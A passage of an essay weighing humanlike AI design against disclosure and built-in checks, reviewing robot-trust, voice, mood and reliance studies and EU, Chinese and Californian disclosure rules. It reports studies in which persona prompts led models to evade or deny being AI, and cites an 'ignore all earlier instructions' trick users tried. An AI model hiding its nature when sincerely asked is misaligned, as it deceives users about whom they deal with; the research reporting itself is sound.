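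Pressing the button is a good measure of avoidance, and someone who has pressed it and left can no longer check anything. The pictures also included ten people with unusual features, such as bionic prostheses, whom Strait and colleagues classed as highly humanlike "agents" alongside the androids. The worry about prejudice against disabled people therefore applies here too.

### A robot that interrupts

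The experiment in which Pepper's errors damaged people's trust comes closer to filling the gap that Alipour and colleagues found. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied 50 men who each talked with the robot in person. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Half the men met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh". The other half met one that stayed motionless but had the same script. A hidden operator controlled both versions. Each interaction had three parts:

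1. The man and the robot chatted for four minutes about a subject such as travel, music or superpowers.
2. He imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items. The robot then argued for an item he hadn't picked.
3. He ranked five paintings, listened to the robot's critique and had a chance to change his ranking.

Each man went through this three times. In the first two rounds, the robot stayed on topic and reasoned sensibly. In the third, it interrupted him, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

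Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that the robot's score for influence over decisions fell from 0.25 before the errors to 0.10 after them. The men also reported much less trust in both versions of the robot.

The errors clearly caused most of the loss of trust, but it is less clear how much the gestures mattered. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot, while Drexel University describes a sharp fall for both robots. The researchers' own article for general readers, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), explains that the difference expressiveness made was in how people's brains handled the errors.

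The most surprising result was that oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding between people, rose when the robot made mistakes. Among the men who met the expressive robot, those with higher levels trusted it less and took less of its advice. The researchers think that oxytocin was part of a state of vigilance. In their analysis, two regions at the front of the brain worked together more closely when the expressive robot erred. This closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence from the robot. But these links come from exploratory analyses of about 25 men, and the team's further checks gave them only weak support.

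The experiment can't show that vigilance involved scrutinising the robot's reasons. Those reasons were bad in the third round, so a man was right to ignore them whether he had listened carefully or was merely tired of the interruptions. If the robot had interrupted him and then made a good argument, the researchers could have seen whether he still recognised it.

The experiment fills half of the gap. It measured behaviour in a live encounter, but the outcomes listed in its abstract don't include eeriness, and Pepper is a cartoonish robot that few people would mistake for a human. The men became wary because of how it behaved, which suggests people can respond to a machine's bad conduct even when its face isn't eerie. Making the machine polite, another obvious option for designers, doesn't seem to prevent that response. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* reached the conclusion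 in its title with robots that had no human form. However, all of Pepper's partners were young men, and women or older people might react differently.

In the dissertation *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) also followed people who worked with a robot on four consecutive days. Those who began with a reliable robot showed less activity at the front of the brain when they switched to one that made errors. A defender of unease might say that the comfortable start had made them less watchful. But the drop may only mean that they had lost interest, because elsewhere in the dissertation reliable robots increased this activity during shared mental tasks.

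### A symptom checker with two voices

Another experiment was about voices. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken AI recommendation, which the researchers had scripted to agree with the participant's choice half the time and contradict it otherwise. After hearing it, they chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

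Each person heard four recommendations in a humanlike voice, which took audible breaths and said "ähm" (the participants spoke German), and four in a flat, lower-pitched, slightly slower synthetic voice. Apart from the breaths and hesitations, the content was the same. The table gives averages over all 648 trials, half with each kind of recommendation.

| Outcome | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
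| People changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Time taken to choose again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

People gave up their own diagnosis in nearly half the cases after hearing two or three sentences from a machine. Their confidence rose by almost a point when the machine agreed with them but barely fell when it disagreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this difference as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs.

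The voice made no detectable difference to any of these results. For confidence and decision time, the data were precise enough to make a large difference unlikely. People changed their diagnosis in only four of the 324 trials in which the AI agreed with them, so the data on that outcome were much less precise, and the voice could still have a sizeable effect on it.

Participants did notice the difference between the voices, rating the machine-like one as less warm, less pleasant and less trustworthy, though equally competent. They reported less trust without a matching change in behavior, as in several of the studies Alipour and colleagues reviewed.

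These results are weaker evidence of scrutiny than they seem, because Röthlingshöfer and colleagues didn't score any answer as correct. They had built each case from the symptoms of a particular disease, but they aren't doctors, and no clinician had validated the cases. A person who changed her diagnosis may have corrected a mistake or abandoned the right answer. People may have spent the extra three seconds after a disagreement thinking about the symptoms or just hesitating.

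A plain synthetic voice also does not necessarily cause unease. The researchers asked whether the voices were pleasant, warm and natural, but not whether they were eerie, and people rated even the humanlike voice as fairly artificial. The experiment is therefore better evidence about plainly artificial design, such as the ring modulator that Schneier and Raghavan propose, than about the uncanny valley. Listeners may recognize a machine's voice immediately and still be no more careful about what it tells them.

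Uneasy people may check a machine's advice less carefully. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports research by Sidney Scott-Sharoni suggesting that people like personable AI more but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic. Obedience would be useful with a robotic guide dog, whose owner's safety depends on following its directions, but dangerous with an AI that gives unreliable medical advice.

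### Whether feeling bad makes people think harder

Defenders of the unease can also cite a more general idea in psychology, that people tend to assume all is well and rely on habit when they feel good, and to look more closely when they feel bad, suspect a trick or struggle to read something. If that is true, an eerie machine might lead its users to judge more carefully, though nobody has yet shown this directly.

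The best support comes from research on mood. In *Mood and Persuasion*, Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1990) put students in a happy or sad mood by having them recall an event from their own lives. The students then heard strong or weak arguments for raising student fees. Strong arguments persuaded the sad students more than weak ones did, but the happy students found both about equally persuasive. This shows that the sad students were scrutinising the arguments rather than just resisting them.

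But unpleasant feelings don't all have the same effect, so what is true of sadness may not be true of eeriness. *Judgment Under Emotional Certainty and Uncertainty* (Tiedens and Linton, 2001) found that people relied more on shortcuts, such as stereotypes or a speaker's expertise, when they felt emotions that come with a sense of certainty, such as anger and disgust, and thought more carefully when they felt emotions that come with uncertainty, such as fear. Eeriness may therefore make people quicker to judge if it is mainly a kind of disgust, as the disease theory suggests, but it may make them check more carefully if it is closer to the uncertainty about a threat that McAndrew and Koehnke describe.

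Suspicion has a similar problem. For *Something Smells Fishy*, Lee, Kim and Schwarz (2015) exposed some students to the smell of fish oil and asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Those students were more likely to notice that the Ark was Noah's. But the experiment was small, and scrutiny involves continuing to accept what is true as well as spotting trick questions.

Larger experiments suggest that people who become warier of false information often trust accurate information less too. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, tips for judging the news and media coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones. A vague sense that a voice is odd gives people much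 less help than these explicit warnings in telling true claims from false ones.

Difficult reading has the worst record of making people more careful. It matters here because a near-human voice with an odd rhythm can also take more effort to follow. For *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the problems in a clear font, 90 per cent got at least one wrong, compared with 35 per cent of those who read them in a font that was hard to read.

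That is an enormous effect for a font, but *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect on the number of correct answers. The difficult fonts did slow people down slightly. People can evidently take longer without thinking better, which is another reason not to read too much into the extra seconds in the symptom-checker experiment.

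### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied how eerie an adviser was, mixed right advice with wrong and then scored what people did with each. A direct test would have to do all three, and it could work as follows:

1. The researchers build one adviser in four versions that use the same words and make the same mistakes. One is plainly artificial, one is near-human and eerie, one is convincingly human, and one is unpleasant without being eerie, perhaps because of a constant hum.
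2. Other people rate the versions beforehand to confirm that only the near-human one is eerie.
3. Participants talk with one version while working on problems that have known answers, such as finding a dose in a medicine leaflet. The adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and participants can open the leaflet themselves if they are willing to spend half a minute on it.
4. The researchers pay for correct answers, deduct a little for time, and record which advice people accept and how often they open the leaflet.

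The unpleasant version is meant to separate eeriness from annoyance. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* offers a useful model for the ratings. It turned each of five pictures of uncanny robots into a gradual series from more mechanical to more human, then tested which series best reproduced the uncanny valley.

The main result would be the difference between the share of right advice people accept and the share of wrong advice they accept. For the shopkeeper, this gap is zero when he is comfortable or avoidant and 55 percentage points when he scrutinises. If the eerie version widened the gap, unease would be leading to scrutiny. If people accepted less advice of both kinds and the gap stayed the same, unease would be leading to avoidance. If the humming version widened the gap just as much, designers could get the same benefit without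 making anything creepy. Another group could use the plain version with an added checking step, to test whether unease widens the gap more than a simple reminder does.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than most so far. Suppose the gap varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers would then need about 390 people for each version, or nearly 1,600 for all four, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions.

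Researchers should also bring the participants back several times over a month or more, because people who check advice more carefully when a machine feels strange might stop doing so once they get used to it.

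## Whether disclosure and built-in checks can replace the unease

If unease fades after a few meetings, people need a safeguard that doesn't depend on how they feel. A company could have its machine say at the start of every call that it is a machine. A hospital could set up its software so that doctors must enter a diagnosis before the AI system's suggestion appears.

Disclosure and built-in checks should meet the same tests as the unease. They have to reach everyone, including children and people who don't know what to look for, and keep working the hundredth time someone encounters them. They should help people tell good output from bad, not just make them wary of all of it. Criminals shouldn't be able to get round them easily. They also shouldn't burden people who have done nothing wrong, as a compulsory metallic voice for machines might burden a woman who speaks through a device.

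### Answering when asked

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The company that deploys the system can add a label or a recorded announcement. This is cheap, but a dishonest company can leave it out, users learn to ignore it, and a phone call has no screen to keep a label visible. Developers can also hide a watermark in the sound or text, but someone has to run software to find it, and detecting synthetic speech during a live call is still an unsolved problem.

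Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue for adding "disclosure by design", in which the model itself says it is an AI system whenever someone directly asks. The question "Are you a human?" would prompt this disclosure, but "Are you my girlfriend?" would not, because software can play that role too. People who enjoy role-play could therefore continue without constant reminders and still check whenever they wanted.

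They also considered a standard safe phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any model identify itself. It would be easy to remember, but it would help only people who had heard of it, and an attacker would know which words to train a model to ignore.

This kind of disclosure works only if someone asks for it. A father who hears what sounds like his kidnapped daughter is unlikely to ask whether he is talking to software. Gausen and colleagues concede this and hope that public campaigns will encourage people to ask.

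### How people try to find out

*RealityTest* (2026), from the same institute, investigated what people actually ask when they are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI system. In a survey of 503 people in Britain, 63 per cent said they had been unsure at some point, mostly in customer service. The researchers wrote scenarios based on these accounts and on Reddit discussions, then showed them to 784 people in 49 countries. Participants typed or spoke what they would say next to find out what they were talking to, giving 3,152 replies in five languages.

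| What people did | Share of replies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked directly | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asked something personal | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
| Asked for a show of ability | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried a trick that works on AI systems | 3.2% | An order to ignore all earlier instructions and give a pancake recipe |
| Asked no such question | 37.3% | Looking for confirmation elsewhere, or leaving |

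Fewer than a third of participants asked directly, even though the researchers had told them to find out. Direct questions were rarest in scenarios involving deception, such as scams and online dating. The researchers suggest that people on a dating site may be afraid of offending a real match. A safeguard that depends on a direct question will therefore be used least often in cases of deception, when people most need it.

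### How often models admit it

Both studies gave models a *system prompt*, the instructions that a company writes for a model before a conversation starts, and then asked them what they were. In Gausen and colleagues' study, six models each answered 20 versions of the question under each of 35 system prompts, ten times over, for a total of 7,000 text tests per model. Most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when they were instructed only to be a helpful assistant. When they were given a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed it less than 50 per cent of the time. When the models were also instructed not to mention being AI, every model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5 per cent of its text replies.

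Companies assign personas for ordinary reasons, so a shop that names its chatbot Jane may unintentionally make it less likely to disclose that it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues added an instruction to always disclose this when asked, but the disclosure rate still stayed below 25 per cent with prompts that forbade disclosure.

*RealityTest* used direct questions people had written or recorded, and personas such as a bank's customer-service agent. The 17 text models disclosed that they were AI in 8 to 92 per cent of their replies, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest, and the six speech models did so in 10 to 57 per cent. Models from the same company can differ widely, as OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13 per cent of its replies and its GPT-5.1 in 86 per cent. These figures count evasive answers as failures, so a model with a rate of 8 per cent did not necessarily claim to be human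 in the rest of its replies.

The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did (26 per cent against 18 in text, and 37 against 10 in speech), so a user who gets a vague answer should reword the question.

The researchers also gave the best three models of each kind increasingly strict instructions. The models disclosed that they were AI 75 to 91 per cent of the time with no role to play, 52 to 78 per cent with a role, and 3 to 27 per cent with a role and the added sentence "Never say you are AI". Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90 per cent to below 5.

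Combining the two halves of the study gives a rough estimate. If 31 of every 100 people who want to know ask directly, and a good model playing a role discloses to between 52 and 78 per cent of them, only 16 to 24 of the 100 get a plain answer. Some of the others may work it out, for instance when their new match can't make a video call.

Gausen and colleagues argue that built-in disclosure is the only method that companies deploying a model can't remove on their own. This is what they hope developers will build; for now, a one-sentence instruction can remove it. They suggest training models to disclose that they are AI whatever a company's instructions, while still letting companies change style and persona. This seems achievable for models that developers run on their own computers. But a fraudster who downloads a model can retrain it, and will presumably train it to deny being an AI. So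 although "yes, I'm an AI" is good evidence, a denial is only weak evidence that the speaker is human.

### What a machine claims about itself

A machine can answer that one question truthfully and still mislead people in other ways. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, sort machines by whether they claim human likeness, agency (acting on goals of their own) and selfhood (a lasting identity with feelings). Each level adds a claim to the one below. The table applies the levels to an imaginary kitchen speaker that reminds a woman to take her blood-pressure tablets.

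| Level | What the machine claims | The reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, none | Nothing | A light and a beep at eight o'clock |
| 1, transparent | Human likeness | "I'm only a machine, but your tablets are due." |
| 2, implicit | Human likeness and agency | "I've looked at your week, and I think you should take them now." |
| 3, explicit | Human likeness, agency and selfhood | "I'll be so sad if you forget again." |

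Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be the standard for most products. They think Level 2 needs a strong reason, such as helping a child learn. Level 3 might be acceptable only in extreme cases, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until human help arrives. Even then, they want the user to have agreed beforehand, in a real conversation about the risks.

The higher levels can change what people do. In one experiment, the robot NAO tried to influence people's estimates of how many jelly beans were in a jar. Saying "It would make me happy if you used my guess" swayed them significantly more than appealing to its computer vision. Its happiness had nothing to do with the number of beans, so people were giving its advice more weight for a bad reason.

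The framework helps identify such claims, but it gives corrections a lot of weight. Under its rules, a robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" is at Level 3, but it returns to Level 1 if it then explains that robots can't love. People's attachment to ELIZA suggests that users' feelings may not change so quickly. It is also unclear where the framework would place a machine that gives the uncertain answers about its moral status that Schwitzgebel and Sebo recommend. Babel and colleagues call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie" at present, although they say they take no position on whether AI can be sentient.

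Nor do the levels measure accuracy. The speaker could remain at Level 1 for years while giving the woman the wrong dose.

### What people do once they know

Telling people they are dealing with a machine changes some of their behaviour. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in which a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that didn't disclose it was a machine sold as much as proficient human staff. When the same chatbot disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by nearly 80 per cent, and customers were curt with it and judged it less knowledgeable.

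Some of those customers may have been better off not buying, but the experiment gives no evidence that disclosure helped them judge the offer. It does show why companies won't disclose voluntarily, since honest companies would lose business to the others.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct this reaction. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which both players do well if they cooperate. Software was better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, but only when people didn't know it was software. Those who knew cooperated less, even after many rounds with a cooperative partner.

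In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the effect of labelling news headlines as AI-generated on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It appeared for both true and false headlines, which suggests that people were avoiding headlines with the AI label rather than scrutinising them.

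Labeling a message as AI-generated does not always change its effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. This effect did not differ significantly whether the label named an AI model, named a human expert, or was absent, even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The participants in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' symptom-checker experiment also knew they were hearing an AI system and often deferred to it anyway.

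These results are less contradictory than they look. People who learn that a sales caller is a machine can hang up, and many do, but someone reading an argument still has to judge it for herself, because knowing who wrote it doesn't tell her whether it is sound. Disclosure is worth having because people are entitled to know whom they are dealing with, and because it can stop someone from falling in love with a person who doesn't exist. However, there is little evidence that it helps people catch mistakes.

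### Checks that interrupt acceptance

To catch a machine's mistakes, people need a step that makes them think before they accept its answer, which researchers call a *cognitive forcing function*. The best-known test is reported in *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). In it, 199 people had to replace one ingredient in pictured meals to lower the carbohydrates. A simulated AI system gave suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation or a confidence level. Others had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to request it.

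People who had to choose, wait or click before seeing a suggestion followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw them immediately with an explanation. But users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably drop the most protective one, just as it would drop an eerie voice.

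Answering first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who had to record their own findings before seeing its output agreed with the system less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The study was very small, but its participants were professionals doing something close to their normal work. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, in which case the check causes a kind of avoidance.

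Later experiments with language models have shown a similar problem. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people solve logic questions from a law-school admission test or estimate quantities in pictures. Each person answered alone, saw the model's advice, then answered again. The researchers tried a disclaimer, highlights where the model was uncertain, and advice that left people to work out the final answer themselves. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In some cases, people became more confident after a bad decision.

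The most promising result comes from giving people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model also provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Unlike an explanation, a source lets the reader compare the answer with something other than the model's own output. For the woman with the tablets, a picture of the relevant line in the leaflet would probably help more than a creepy voice or a disclaimer.

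Disclosure and built-in checks don't help against a cloned voice, since a fraudster won't build them into his own call. The listener needs a check that the caller doesn't control. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission advised people who get an urgent call that seems to be from a relative to phone the relative back on a number they already know, which works however good the clone is.

Calling back also takes so little time that people don't need to feel uneasy to justify it. Suppose the call takes $2 worth of someone's time and the fraud would take $2,000. By the smoke-detector rule, calling back is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 2 / (2 + 2,000), or about 0.1 per cent. Almost every unexpected request for money is riskier than that, so calling back is worthwhile every time, even when the voice sounds perfect.

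The table compares these safeguards with the unease. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, which is thin in places, especially on habituation.

| Safeguard | Reaches everyone | Survives habituation | Separates good output from bad | Resists fraudsters | Spares other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unease | Perhaps not people over 60 | Probably not | No good evidence | No | No |
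| Notice at the start | Those who take it in | Doubtful | Apparently not | No | Yes |
| Truthful answer when asked | Those who ask | Probably | No | No | Mostly |
| Answering first | Everyone who uses the software | Unknown | Mixed results | Not designed to | Yes, but users dislike it |
| Sources to check | Those who read them | Unknown | Yes, in one experiment | Not designed to | Yes |
| Calling back | Those who know to do it | Probably | Not designed to | Yes | Mostly |

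Of the safeguards for honest companies' machines, only a notice at the start works without the user having to suspect anything. Governments have mostly chosen to require it.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The rule exempts cases in which this is obvious and some police work. Companies that use AI to make deepfakes must label them, and those that use systems to infer emotions from people's faces or voices must tell the people concerned. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

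Article 50 also requires generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay never covered chatbot notices or deepfake labels. All these duties now apply.

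The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as telling people that they are dealing with AI. They aren't binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them. One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. Putting a line in the terms and conditions or calling the system an "assistant" won't be. The Commission expects repeated reminders where the risk is greater, for example with children, AI companions or medical advice, but warns that too many notices lead to "banner blindness".

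Systems must also disclose what they are whenever someone asks. An assistant that evaded the question as often as many of the models in *RealityTest* would fall well short of this requirement. An AI agent that books a table or negotiates a contract must also reveal whom it acts for, which partly addresses Schneier and Raghavan's concern that a machine follows the agenda of whoever controls it.

Article 50 doesn't limit how humanlike a machine can be. At most, it gives companies a mild reason to make their machines plainly artificial, because the Commission counts visible mechanical parts and a robotic voice as signs that a machine's nature is obvious. But a provider can't rely on this exception to the disclosure requirement if the general public, including children or people with disabilities, might use the system. The Commission also doesn't consider distinctive sounds enough on their own,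 so a company that adopted the ring modulator would still need a spoken notice.

The guidelines exclude cases where one person passes an AI system's output to another. On that reading, a woman who types sentences for a device to speak wouldn't have to announce anything, because her listeners are talking to her.

Article 5 of the Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Babel and colleagues think it may already cover some Level 3 machines. If so, the law would forbid the kitchen speaker's display of sadness only when it caused someone significant harm, and would still allow its voice.

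### China and California

Five Chinese government agencies issued rules on humanlike services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A companion app is the typical case, while a chatbot that only tracks parcels seems to fall outside the rules.

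The agencies' December 2025 draft would have required prominent notices that the user was dealing with AI. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* describes further pop-up reminders for users who showed signs of dependence or had used the service for more than two hours. The draft would also have barred providers from having design goals of replacing users' social relationships, controlling them psychologically or getting them addicted. These provisions show what the agencies intended, but not the exact wording now in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classes Article 10 of the final rules as a design requirement.

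The draft's ban on such goals comes closer to limiting humanlike design than anything in Article 50. But it applies to what a company is trying to achieve, so the company could still give a companion a lifelike face and voice. The ban could also be hard to enforce, because a company can say that it wanted its users to be happy and that they chose to use the companion for eight hours a day.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. Operators must clearly say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must always say that the chatbot isn't human, and repeat this at least every three hours along with a reminder to take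 a break. Operators also need a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time.

A California law in force since 2019 bans bots from hiding what they are to deceive people about a sale or an election. Gausen and colleagues cite it as a general duty to disclose, but it wouldn't cover a bot that hid its nature merely to keep someone company.

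Senate Bill 243 mentions humanlike features in its definition of a companion chatbot but doesn't restrict them. A Californian company can give its chatbot any voice and have it tell an adult user that it missed her, as long as she isn't misled into thinking it is human.
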